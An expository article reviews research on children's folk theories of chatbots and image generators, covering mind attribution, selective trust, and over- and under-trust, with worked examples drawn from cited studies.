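# What children's beliefs about chatbots and image generators show about misplaced trust in AI

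## Folk theories, and what it means to trust a system too much or too little

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, by text or speech. Today it usually runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. An image generator is a program that produces a new picture from a written or spoken request. Many children use these programs without being taught how they work, and come up with their own explanations. A child may think that a chatbot looks up its answers, that somebody is typing them, or that it is a sort of friend who has read everything. Each explanation gives the child a different reason to believe or doubt its answers.

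An explanation of this kind is a folk theory, an informal account that a person without expert knowledge uses to predict how a system will behave. The anthropologist Willett Kempton set out the idea in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986). He called these theories "folk" because a social group shares them and its members picked them up from everyday experience or from one another. He called them "theories" because they rest on abstractions that fit many similar situations, and people use them to predict what will happen and decide what to do. He contrasted them with the institutionalized theories that specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

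People with a wrong theory of a device tend to repeat the same mistake, while people who only lack information about it make scattered ones. An observer who knows the wrong theory can predict which mistake it will lead to.

### The thermostat study

Kempton chose thermostats because nobody has to study them at school and because using one means turning a single dial, which a machine can record. He drew on interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy in general and with 12 people about thermostats, then compared their answers with automatic hourly records from townhouses in New Jersey.

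Kempton found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room at the setting. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap controls water. One informant, a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal.

Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct, so Bill was wrong about the mechanism, and his error had a direction. In a cold house he would turn the dial up high to get the heat out fast, and turn it down a little later. The furnace runs at a constant rate whatever the setting, so the extra turn does not make the air warm up any sooner. If he forgets to turn the dial back, he wastes fuel. Someone who thinks that the householder has to balance incoming heat against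 losses by hand will also fiddle with the dial a good deal. In one of the New Jersey houses somebody adjusted it at least hourly whenever anyone was likely to be awake. (Kempton had no interviews from that house, and he allowed that a family quarrel over the temperature might leave a similar record.)

Two of the 12 people gave the valve theory in full, and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study that Kempton cites, 62% of residents thought a cold house would reach the desired temperature sooner with the thermostat turned all the way up. From these results and one other small study, he estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory.

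Kempton resisted the conclusion that people should simply learn the correct account. Someone who thinks of the dial as a valve will correctly expect a lower setting at night to save fuel. One informant's husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, believed it would not, because the furnace would have to work so hard in the morning. The valve theory can also be useful on a cold evening, since a person coming in from outside still feels chilly when the air first reaches the right temperature. Similarly, a child who pictures a chatbot as a person who sometimes makes things up is wrong about how it works but may still check its answers. The errors a theory leads to matter more than how closely it matches an engineer's description.

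Kempton also ran into two difficulties that anyone who studies children's beliefs will meet. The first is that folk theories are hard to dislodge. Three people told him that they had repeatedly tried and failed to persuade a husband or wife that turning up the dial does not heat the house faster. He thought that they had argued against a single belief when they needed to replace a whole theory. The second is that an interview can prompt people to invent a theory. Pressed to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night, Bill came up with a partial feedback theory. Seven months later he told Kempton that the questioning had "forced it upon me" and that he had since forgotten it. A seven-year-old who is asked what a chatbot is may likewise make up a theory on the spot. Kempton also reports the view of the education researcher Andrea diSessa that such beliefs are often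 loose collections of fragments, each cued by a particular situation, rather than theories. Kempton thought his own informants were more coherent than that, but conceded that the word "theory" might imply too much consistency.

### How the systems produce their outputs

A language model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further so that its answers are more useful and more often correct. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, describe the output as "statistically plausible responses". Such responses are very often true, and many chatbots can also search the web or run a calculation before they answer. But the same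 process also produces false sentences, which can read just as smoothly as true ones.

Many image generators use a method called diffusion. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to estimate the noise so that a program can remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the words of the request to guide each step. Other generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Either way, the result reflects what usually goes with those words in the training pictures. The generator does not have to find an existing photograph or combine parts of old ones, although it can come close to copying a picture that appeared many times in its training data. A realistic picture is therefore not evidence that the scene took place.

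### Seeing a mind, saying one trusts, and relying

When researchers and journalists write that children "trust" a chatbot or "treat it as human," they often combine at least four attitudes into one. A child can judge that the chatbot thinks and acts, judge that it feels, say they trust it, and act on what it says.

The distinction between thinking and feeling comes from a large online survey about how people perceive minds. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed questionnaires in which people compared 13 characters, two at a time, including a baby, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The questionnaires covered 18 mental capacities, and the answers fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. Agency included self-control, memory, planning, communication and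 thought. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience, so a single scale from less mind to more could not describe their answers.

Judgments of experience and agency also went with different moral attitudes. Reluctance to harm a character correlated much more strongly with its perceived experience (0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match) than with its perceived agency (0.26). The wish to see a character punished for wrongdoing correlated more strongly with agency. Mind attribution covers both judgments, so a child who says that a chatbot "is smart" and a child who says that it "gets sad" are attributing different mental qualities to it.

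Trust similarly needs to be separated from reliance. Gulati and Oliver give the usual definition of trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good intentions or good behaviour from another. The easiest way to measure it is to ask people. Reliance is acting on or accepting a system's output, and a researcher has to observe it.

The best evidence that people can say they trust a system more without relying on it more comes from an experiment with adults. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) gave 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice that they believed came from ChatGPT, but that actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and could change their answer. They also rated ChatGPT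 on consciousness and 20 other mental states, and reported how much they trusted it. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said that they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they were no more likely to take its advice, with a slightly negative correlation of −0.10. Participants took more advice when they rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence, which overlaps heavily with agency, and slightly less when they rated it higher on experience.

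People who said they trusted the advice on this task did take more of it (a correlation of 0.58). These findings are correlations from a quiz about population figures. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental health.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions. A model's perceived competence predicted how much people trusted it but not how human it seemed to them, which fits the quiz results. Perceived warmth and empathy predicted both, and the effects were stronger on personal topics such as relationship advice. This suggests that seeing a model as human and trusting it are only partly separate, and probably less so as the conversation becomes more intimate.

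In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed American adults a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or showed them no video. The companion video led viewers to attribute more mental capacity to the models, with an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Yet these viewers reported less trust in the models' outputs (4.31) than viewers of the tool video did (4.77).

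Children show a comparable gap between attribution and behaviour, at least toward robots. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) had 94 Italian children aged three to nine guess which of two boxes hid a doll, after a partner, either a person or a humanoid robot, had guessed first. The children credited the robot with much less of a mind than the person but followed the two about equally. This is limited evidence, because the partner always guessed right in the opening phase. Following was therefore sensible whoever the partner was, and the children's beliefs about minds may have had little effect on their choices.

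### Why people see a person in a machine

Anthropomorphism is the habit of ascribing human characteristics to something that is not human. People do it readily, but to varying degrees. *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) presents the most widely used account of when they do it, a three-factor theory. The first factor is elicited agent knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things, especially things that resemble a person. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict what an agent will do. For example, someone might explain an unpredictable program by saying "it's in a bad mood today." The third is sociality motivation, the desire for company, which leads lonely people to find companions in objects.

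All three factors apply to a talking program. It uses the first person and answers in sentences, its behaviour is hard to predict, and it is available when friends are not. Children also know less about machines, which gives them a further reason to rely on what they know of people. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, used these factors to sort the design features in 35 studies of children under 18. They matched human-like personas to agent knowledge, help that adapts to the child to effectance, and supportive companionship to sociality. They had to add a factor of their own for chatbots presented as fantasy characters, which children anthropomorphized even though the characters did not look human. The match between adaptive help and effectance seems loose, since a tutor that adjusts to a child may well be easier to predict than one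 that does not.

The three-factor theory explains when someone will see a program as a person. Someone who does will not necessarily believe its output, and psychologists use a different tool to study whether they will.

### The selective-trust task

Selective trust means preferring one informant to another based on what you know about their accuracy, knowledge or character. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, describe the standard test that developmental psychologists use for it in young children. A child watches two speakers name familiar objects. One names a car and a dog correctly, while the other calls the car a "ball" and the dog an "apple". The child then sees two unfamiliar objects. Each speaker points to a different one and calls it the "Toma", an invented word. The experimenter asks the child which one is the Toma.

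The child cannot know the answer, so the choice shows which speaker he or she believed. Children who paid no attention to the speakers' records would split about evenly between the two objects. Careful experimenters also ask the child which speaker was better at naming things, because a child who missed the difference could not have used it. Schütte and colleagues also ran the steps in reverse, presenting the invented word before the evidence of accuracy, to rule out the possibility that children merely pay more attention to a speaker who has been making sense. The five-year-olds still favoured the accurate speaker's object.

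Researchers can replace either speaker with a robot, a voice assistant or a chatbot, but the task then has two limits. Because it forces a choice between informants, a child who picks the chatbot over an unreliable adult shows a preference, but not how far he or she would believe the chatbot alone. Also, the classic speakers are consistently right or consistently wrong, whereas a chatbot is usually right but occasionally wrong in the same confident tone, so a child alone with one has to decide whether to accept each answer.

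### Over-trust and under-trust

Misplaced trust includes both over-trust and under-trust. Over-trust means accepting wrong outputs, or believing a system has abilities or goodwill that it lacks. Under-trust means rejecting correct outputs, or refusing help that would have been sound.

Suppose a child asks a chatbot 100 factual questions and 80 of the answers are right. The child decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The invented figures below compare the child's decisions without help, after a general warning ("chatbots make mistakes, so be careful"), and with a check that exposes errors, such as a source to compare the answers with.

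| Situation | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 77 | 18 | 77 + 2 = 79 |
| After a general warning | 60 | 14 | 60 + 6 = 66 |
| With a check that exposes errors | 76 | 8 | 76 + 12 = 88 |

Unaided, the child makes 18 errors of over-trust and 3 of under-trust. The warning removes 4 errors of over-trust but adds 17 of under-trust, so the child makes 13 fewer correct decisions. Someone who measured only how many answers the child accepted would see a fall from 95 to 74 and might call the warning a success. With the check, acceptance falls only to 84, and the child makes the most correct decisions.

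After the warning, the child accepts 75% of right answers instead of 96%, and 70% of wrong answers instead of 90%. Both rates fall by about the same amount, so the child is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the check, the child still accepts 95% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. Lower trust is better placed only if it falls mainly on the wrong answers, so a study has to count children's decisions about both right and wrong answers to show whether their judgment has improved.

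Real users can also fail to match their trust to the quality of the advice they get. In Colombatto and colleagues' quiz, participants switched to the advised answer in 58% of the cases where it differed from their own. The advice was right about as often as they were, and their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% to 63.1%. Participants who happened to receive better advice did not follow it more often.

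In a follow-up with 604 adults, Chen and colleagues measured reliance as agreement with a fictitious system's answers, some of which contradicted themselves. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to agree with the self-contradictory answers. Half of those answers were correct by design, so rejecting one did not always mean rejecting an error.

A general warning can still be worth giving. The table counts every mistake equally, but some do more harm than others. On the same figures, the warning does more good than harm once accepting a wrong answer is more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is easy to imagine for a question about medicines, but not for one about capital cities. Whether the warning helps also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If the child went on accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, the warning would help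 with a chatbot that was right fewer than 49 times in 100. With one that was right 95 times in 100, the warning would lead the child to make about 19 fewer correct decisions, instead of 13 fewer.

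## What children say a chatbot is: interviews and attribution questionnaires

To learn how children explain a chatbot, some researchers ask an open question, such as "What is Alexa?", and sort the answers. Others use an attribution questionnaire, in which they ask about one quality at a time, such as whether the system thinks, feels pain or deserves kind treatment. Many also ask for a reason, because two children can give the same answer for different reasons.

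### A questionnaire about three machines

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 American children aged four to eleven about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba and a humanoid robot called Nao. Each child first watched a video of about 20 seconds in which the machine did its usual job. The interviewer then asked, for example, whether Alexa has feelings, like happy and sad. A "no" scored 0. If the child said yes, the interviewer asked how much, and scored "a little bit" as 1, "a medium amount" as 2 and "a lot" as 3. Questions about treatment worked the same way, such as whether it is okay to hit the machine and, if not, how bad it is.

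The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions which the same children tend to answer alike. They found three groups: experiences such as hunger, pain and fear; mental abilities such as thinking and knowing good from bad; and moral treatment. The first two resemble the dimensions of experience and agency that Gray and colleagues found in their online survey. Alexa was a partial exception, because children's answers about whether it could be upset or have feelings grouped with their answers about thinking rather than those about hunger and pain. Flanagan and colleagues describe this as roughly the idea of a thinking and feeling agent without a body.

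Most scores were low. Nao averaged 1.19 out of 3 on mental abilities, Alexa 1.06 and Roomba 0.66. Nao averaged 0.83 on experience and Roomba 0.35, with no reliable difference between Roomba and Alexa. Yet all three machines scored about 1.9 on moral treatment, so children objected to hitting a vacuum cleaner even though they hardly thought it could feel. One ten-year-old said that yelling might break the microphone sensors, while another said that the robot "will actually feel really sad." Without a "why" question, these two objections would look the same, although the first child was protecting property and the second a creature with feelings.

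The mental-ability score fell by about 0.16 points for each year of age, or about 1.1 points between the ages of four and eleven. That drop is larger than Alexa's average score for the whole sample. But when the interviewer asked whether each machine was more like a person or a computer, the researchers detected no difference by age, and Alexa's ratings were well toward the computer end. A four-year-old and an eleven-year-old may therefore agree that Alexa is like a computer but disagree about what such a computer can do, so a parent who hears "it's a computer" learns little about what the child expects from it.

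The questionnaire also covered whether children believe the machines mean well. In one story, Alexa said something that made a person cry. Only 24% of the children thought Alexa had done it on purpose, but 79% thought it could have chosen not to. Children who credited Alexa with more mental ability were somewhat more likely to think it had a choice, and the belief that machines could have avoided harm was common up to the age of about nine. A child who believes this has a reason to assume that a talking machine takes care over what it tells them. Assuming this would mean trusting the machine's goodwill too much, even if the child didn't overestimate its knowledge.

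A short explanation of programming did not stop most of the children who heard it from believing that machines can choose freely. The interviewer told 16 children, most of whom seemed confused by the word "programmed," that it means someone made the machine do something. Thirteen of them said a machine could still choose to go against its program, compared with about half of the other children. The explanation probably did not cause the difference, since the children who heard it understood less to begin with.

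### From voice assistants to generative AI

Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch (2021), in *Children's mental, social, and moral attributions toward a familiar digital voice assistant*, found that children aged six to ten credited a voice assistant with some mental and social qualities, and that younger children did so more. In the work on voice assistants, children generally attribute more thought than feeling to the device, and older children attribute less of both.

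Those devices also gave children plenty of evidence of their limits. A six-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that Alexa could not get upset, because the child had tried it and Alexa had replied that it was not sure about that. Present-day chatbots usually answer such questions fluently, whether they deny having feelings or respond warmly, so children no longer get the clue that a device's failure to answer gave them.

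Children seem to judge chatbots much as they judged smart speakers. In the experiment reported in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children credited a "SmartBot" with about as much agency as a person called Ms. Shelby, but with less capacity for experience. The paper cites an earlier study in which children aged four to eight judged a smart speaker the same way.

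Age made no difference to how much agency or experience the children saw in the SmartBot, although other studies found a decline with age for robots and speakers. The researchers suggest that a program with no physical presence blurs the line between person and machine, and so may delay the decline. That is plausible, but a single study can also miss a decline by chance or because its participants are too close in age. The evidence does not yet justify assuming that children stop believing in a chatbot's mind at the same age as they stop believing in a vacuum cleaner's.

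Xu, Thomas and colleagues (2025) examined the same question with preschool and primary-school children in *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?* Ying Xu, the paper's first author, told Children and Screens, a non-profit institute for digital media and child development, that her research had found little evidence of children confusing AI with people. She said that even four-year-olds recognize that they are dealing with a machine and that this differs from dealing with a person.

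Children who know what a chatbot is may still not notice when they are talking to one. Xu also described work on spoken conversation in which children struggled to tell an AI's responses from a human's unless the researchers had told them beforehand. The children often relied on small talk, such as "How are you?" or thanks for a question. Developers can program any chatbot to make small talk, so children who rely on it will misjudge the friendliest chatbots most often.

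### Four recurring beliefs

Children had ideas about what computers are long before computers could converse. *Young Children and Voice Search* describes a review of studies from 1968 to 2012 that sorted these ideas into five types: computers as intelligent machines, omniscient databases, mechanical devices, networks of wires and programmable machines. Children's statements about talking systems today can be grouped under four beliefs, some of which grew out of those earlier ideas, and a child can hold several of them at once.

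The youngest children often place a talking system between a living thing and a machine. Xu and Warschauer (2020) asked children aged three to six to describe a Google Assistant they had just talked to. Most called it a device, a machine or a phone, and 17% called it a human or a girl. Many of the rest would not choose, and said it was magic, or like a human but not one. Only three-year-olds thought it was alive, and every six-year-old called it an artifact. A more sophisticated version of this idea lasts longer with chatbots. Jayathilake and Ma found studies in which children up to the primary years called a chatbot something people had made but that could think for itself.

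Other children see a chatbot as a person-like helper. In 20 of the 35 studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children formed a social relationship with a chatbot, treating it as a friend, teacher, teammate or parent. This belief changes with age more than it fades. Both preschoolers and teenagers treated chatbots as friends and teachers, but only adolescents showed romantic attachment, and only in one study.

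The belief that a computer is a store of facts, by contrast, becomes more common as children learn about computers. *Young Children and Voice Search* describes research in which eight- and eleven-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, believed that a computer already held the results of every possible calculation. Some 12- to 16-year-olds believed that the whole internet was inside one computer. A child who thinks of a chatbot this way would expect it to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, and would have no reason to expect the well-formed false answer that a language model can produce instead.

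A similar belief may explain how some pupils check a chatbot. In *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025), 63 American pupils, first-graders and sixth- to eighth-graders, questioned a chatbot about astronomy, shoes or dinosaurs for three to ten minutes. The pupils called it "knowledgeable" and "smart." Several tested it with questions they could already answer. One seventh-grader asked several questions, including how big a T. rex was, and concluded from the correct replies that she could rely on it. This is a reasonable way to judge an encyclopedia, but it works less well for a language model, which is usually most accurate on widely written-about subjects, the ones a child is likely to know already.

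Finally, children see chatbots as tools made by people. In *Alexa, What Are You?*, Festerling and Siraj (2020) found that children aged six to ten often described Alexa in terms of computer chips and hard disks. Some reasoned that people put their own intelligence into the machines they build, so a machine could never be cleverer than its maker. In Flanagan and colleagues' interviews, children began to recognize at about age eight that a machine's programming limits what it can do, and at about ten that this holds even when the result is harmful.

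This last belief is the closest to the truth, and adults tend to welcome it. But children who believe that "people programmed it" may also think that somebody wrote or checked each answer, which is not how a language model works. So as children grow older, they seem to replace some errors with others. The table lists the mistakes a child would make by acting on each belief.

| Belief | Wrong outputs the child would tend to accept | Sound outputs the child would tend to reject |
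|---|---|---|
| Between a living thing and a machine | Claims the system makes about its own feelings or experiences, especially when it is chatty | Correct answers in a flat or mechanical style |
| Person-like helper | Bad advice in a caring tone, since a friend would not do harm | Correct answers from a system that has seemed rude or inattentive |
| Store of facts | Invented facts, dates and sources | Explanations, feedback or ideas that nobody could simply look up |
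| Tool made by people | Errors that the child assumes its makers would have removed | Original or unexpected answers that the child thinks nobody could have programmed |

Researchers have tested few of these predictions individually. In Jayathilake and Ma's review, children who met repeated failures sometimes gave up on a chatbot altogether, which gives some support to the prediction in the second row. Beliefs about pictures need a separate list because a picture is not an answer to a question.

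### Calling it a machine and talking to it as a friend

Asking children what kind of thing a chatbot is doesn't fully show how they will treat it. Jayathilake and Ma found eight studies in which children correctly explained that people had programmed the chatbot, then asked for its favourite colour or whether it was happy. The reviewers call this "dual consciousness" and describe it as a willing suspension of disbelief. Some children could even predict the chatbot's disclaimers, such as a sentence beginning "As an AI language model."

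Xu has a simpler explanation for the personal questions. She told Children and Screens that when researchers ask children why they want to know a machine's age or favourite breakfast, the children often say they are playing. They want to see how the machine will respond to a question it shouldn't be able to answer. If she is right, these questions are a sign that children know the difference between a machine and a person, and should not be counted as evidence of confusion.

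Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, dispute the idea that children's anthropomorphism is all pretence. As Jayathilake and Ma summarize their argument, children's sense of what is human develops partly through dealing with things that combine human and non-human qualities in new ways. A child who grows up with talking programs might then draw the line between people and machines in a different place, without pretending or making a mistake.

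Children's explanations of failure suggest that they are not always playing when they treat a chatbot as a person. In 12 of the reviewed studies, children gave human causes for a breakdown. They said a silent chatbot was hungry, tired, scared or dead, or was not listening. Some of this is surely a joke, but several children acted on their explanation by rephrasing their request in simpler words or with a comparison, as they might for a friend who had not understood. Rephrasing often works when a chatbot has misheard. It does little good when the chatbot has interpreted the question correctly and made up the answer, because the response to a clearer question may be clearer but still made up.

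Jayathilake and Ma regard dual consciousness as protective, and worry that it is largely absent before about age seven, when children are quickest to see life in things. Their evidence for the age pattern is thin. They assigned each study to one or more of Jean Piaget's stages of development by its participants' ages, so a study of children aged five to twelve counted for more than one stage. Some of the patterns rest on two studies, and few of the 35 studies included children under six. They also place two forms of dual consciousness, comparing chatbots with other technology and calling them "human-made yet autonomous," in the preschool stage. They did not find recognition of the chatbot's disclaimers at that stage, but a child who cannot yet read has little chance to show it.

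### What fifth-graders hope for and fear

Children also have beliefs about what will happen to them if they use a chatbot, and these can keep them from accepting good help. In *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) worked with 37 American fifth-graders, aged nine and ten, over three classroom sessions. In the first, the teacher demonstrated ChatGPT, and the children wrote stories and drew pictures about how they might use such a system. In the second, they tried six chatbots that the researchers had built from those ideas, for purposes such as cooking, homework and songwriting. In the third, they rated the six chatbots on criteria they had made up themselves.

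The children hoped for an adviser, a collaborator or something that would take over their chores. One girl wanted help planning her work when her father was too busy. Another child wanted a partner to read the other part in a play. Some wanted the chatbot to do their homework or piano practice.

Their fears were mostly about schoolwork. They expected to learn less, fail tests and get caught. "If you get caught, you might have to retake middle and high school," one child wrote. Others feared being expelled or rejected by colleges, and one feared starving to death after failing to graduate.

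Hardly any of these fears were about the chatbot being wrong. One girl warned that a child who let AI do the homework would get no practice, but she assumed that the homework "won't have any wrong answers." Dangol and colleagues interpret this as implicit trust in the chatbot's accuracy. The same child could therefore refuse a sound explanation of fractions for fear of punishment and accept a false statement about history without questioning it. Telling her that chatbots make mistakes would address her misplaced trust but not her fear of accepting help. A clear rule about which kinds of help the school allows might do more to reduce that fear.

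One boy who was stuck on 457 divided by 9 wanted a refresher on long division rather than the exact answer, "because that would be cheating." That is a good rule for deciding what help to accept, but it does not help him judge whether the explanation is correct.

The main criteria the children drew up were accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity and friendliness. None concerned staying in control, even though many of the children had just described the dangers of depending on the system. One child found the AI "almost like a real person," while another called it "emotionless." Such disagreements between classmates don't show up in average scores by age.

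### How far to believe the answers

The wording of a question can influence the answer. Flanagan and colleagues asked whether Nao would feel hungry if it did not eat breakfast, which suggests that Nao usually eats breakfast. In Dangol and colleagues' second session, children filled in a worksheet that asked them to consider where human judgment would be better than AI, with the teacher in the room. Children in that setting may well report more fears, and more respectable ones, than they would mention to a friend. Only about a quarter of the children in this study had used a chatbot before, so some were probably working out their views as they wrote, as Kempton's informant Bill worked out his when pressed.

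Young children also tend to say yes to yes/no questions regardless of content. If that tendency weakens with age, scores will fall just as they would if children's beliefs had changed. Flanagan and colleagues could not rule this out, but a yes-bias cannot explain all of their results. A child who agreed with everything would have given Alexa and Roomba the same score for mental ability, and the average scores differed. Older children were also less likely to say that a machine could choose to act otherwise, and that question offered two alternatives instead of yes or no. Some of the change with age is therefore probably real, though the bias may exaggerate it.

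Flanagan and colleagues also did not ask the same questions about a person or an ordinary computer, so nobody can tell whether Alexa's 1.06 out of 3 is closer to the score children would give a laptop or a neighbour. The SmartBot experiment is more informative because it included Ms. Shelby for comparison.

The samples are also narrow. Flanagan and colleagues recruited in and around a university town, where 91% of the children's main caregivers had a college degree, and Dangol and colleagues worked in a single school. Of the 35 studies in the 2026 review, 18 came from the United States, five from China and four from South Korea, and 28 used OpenAI's models. Most lasted one session or a few, when a chatbot is still a novelty, so they provide little evidence about children who have talked to the same companion every evening for a year.

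The main weakness of these interviews as evidence of misplaced trust is that they did not compare what children said with what they accepted. The pupils who told Vahedian Movahed and Martin that they could trust the chatbot had mostly asked it one to three questions, and nobody had planted a false answer for them to catch. In Di Dio and colleagues' guessing game, what children said did not match what they accepted. The two are probably still related, since Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi conclude in *The Minds That Matter* that a robot's mental capacities shape whom children believe as well as whom they like. But the kind of capacity probably matters, as it did in Colombatto and colleagues' quiz, where adults went by how intelligent the AI seemed rather than whether it seemed to have feelings. An interviewer who wants to predict whether a child will accept an answer should therefore ask what the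 chatbot knows and how it came to know it, or have the child predict its reply, as false-belief tasks do, before asking about feelings such as sadness.

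## What children and adults think an image generator does

A generated picture of a flooded street misleads people only if they take it for a photograph of a real flood, and it does no harm as an illustration in a story. It therefore matters how children think the program gets the picture. A child who thinks the program found it somewhere, rather than drew it, has a reason to treat it as a record of an event.

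Researchers know much less about what children think image generators do than about children's beliefs about chatbots. The three main studies of image generators covered 71 children in total, whereas Flanagan and colleagues alone interviewed 127. Researchers in only one of the three asked every child to explain how the program worked.

In *I want it to talk like Darth Vader* (2024), Newman, Sun and colleagues describe six workshops they ran in Seattle between February and May 2023. Twelve children aged 7 to 13 worked with adult researchers, using ChatGPT, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 and some music programs. In one session the children typed requests into DALL·E 2 and compared the pictures with what they had expected. In another they used it to illustrate storybooks.

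*Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (Kosoy, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of children aged 5 to 12 at museums in the San Francisco Bay Area, using DALL-E and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. A researcher typed in a few questions and picture requests for each child. One group of 18 answered questions about AI beforehand, and another of 15 answered them both before and after.

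The most recent of the three, *Children Reflect on Their AI-Generated Portraits* (Zanardi, Dedò and Landoni, 2025), involved 26 ten-year-olds in two European school classes. After a lesson on how AI works, each child chose three adjectives and asked Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's image generator, for "a person from elementary school" with those qualities. The children picked one of four pictures as a self-portrait and listed the changes they wanted. Later they wrote about why the program had produced those pictures.

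The two 2024 papers are out of date on picture quality, because generators of that period often garbled lettering and hands, which current ones usually get right. But the children's beliefs may well have persisted.

### Finding pictures

Some children treat an image generator like a search engine. In Seattle, one group asked DALL·E 2 for the "most ridiculous memes on the planet," which would make sense if the program could look through existing memes. The pictures came back with nonsense lettering. The children added "in English," got more nonsense, and moved on to another idea. Adding a language would have helped if a search had returned memes in other languages, but DALL·E 2 was producing the shapes of letters without spelling any words.

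Children in the portrait classes used similar language, even after their lesson. One girl wrote that the program shows people whatever it "finds," even if the result is wrong. Another described what came up when she "searched for strong and tall." People use the word "search" loosely, so these verbs are only weak evidence of how the children thought the program worked. An eight-year-old's request in Kosoy and colleagues' study that DALL-E "show my mom" is also weak evidence. The child may have thought the program had a photograph of the mother, or may have been testing it.

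Many children expect a generator to produce pictures of things that do not exist. Kosoy and colleagues found that 38% of the second group's requests to DALL-E were about real things within the child's reach, compared with 63% of their requests to ChatGPT. Another 28% of the DALL-E requests were for something wholly imaginary. One seven-year-old asked for peanut butter pants. But an image search also returns dragons and cartoons, so a child who makes a fanciful request may still think the generator searches for existing pictures. The researchers had also invited the children to ask the AI to "draw" anything they wanted, which may have given them the idea that it draws.

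### Mixing what people have already made

A ten-year-old in Seattle thought ChatGPT had written lyrics in the style of Ed Sheeran by blending existing songs. Another said it "kind of made a pattern." These remarks were about text, but Newman and colleagues concluded that the children saw generative programs in general as producers of ready-made work, and limited their own ideas to what they thought a program could complete. This form of under-trust is easy to overlook because there is no record of the pictures children never ask for.

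The children in the portrait study expressed a related belief when they wrote that the program had too little data or the wrong data. Many blamed the computer scientists who had supplied the data. Some of this presumably came from the lesson the children had just had.

Adults give similar explanations. For *How do people experience the images created by generative artificial intelligence?* (2025), Rapp, Di Lodovico and colleagues interviewed 20 Italians aged 26 to 71, 15 of whom had never used an image generator. Participants looked at 20 pictures that an early version of the generator Stable Diffusion had made from terms such as "love," "house" and "anarchy," and first described each picture without knowing its origin. The researchers then told them that a program had made it, revealed the term, and showed them a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture most closely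 tied to that term.

One participant, a doctoral student in computer science, thought the house looked American because the program had seen so many North American houses. Another thought the picture of anarchy was gloomy because the usual stories about anarchy are gloomy. These adults attributed skewed pictures to the surrounding culture, while the children mostly blamed a dataset that somebody should fix. The difference is not absolute, since the girl who asked for "strong and tall" thought she got boys because people show boys that way more often.

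This is the most accurate of the theories and helps users predict stereotypes. Of the 101 portraits the children generated, 87% showed a person with light skin and 56% showed a boy. However, Zanardi and colleagues warn that children who blame faulty data may conclude that a repaired program would no longer need checking.

### Drawing to order

Children also describe a generator as something like an artist who takes orders but does not always understand them. One girl wrote about her portrait, "Sometimes we don't understand each other." Another explained that the program makes mistakes because "the computer can't see us," and some children proposed adding a camera. They were right about the cause, since the request contained three adjectives and nothing about the child's face.

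The children often blamed themselves for a poor result, reasoning that the program could not read their minds and they should have been more specific. This belief usefully encourages them to keep trying, but better wording can't fix every fault. One girl who had described herself as adventurous tried repeatedly without getting a picture of a girl.

Adults can find it just as hard to tell why a picture came out wrong. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users were often unsure whether their request or the model had caused a wrong result. One of the artists and hobbyists interviewed for the paper did not know what half the terms on the screen meant, and typed in the box that looked right.

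A human illustrator would also remember a character from one page to the next. The ten-year-old who had talked about blended songs expected the same of DALL·E 2 and was frustrated at having to describe her character Lisa again for every picture. An adult had to explain that, unlike ChatGPT, the program kept no memory of earlier requests. Many current generators work inside a chatbot and can use earlier pictures in the conversation, so the same expectation would now often be correct.

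### Seeing a mind behind the mistakes

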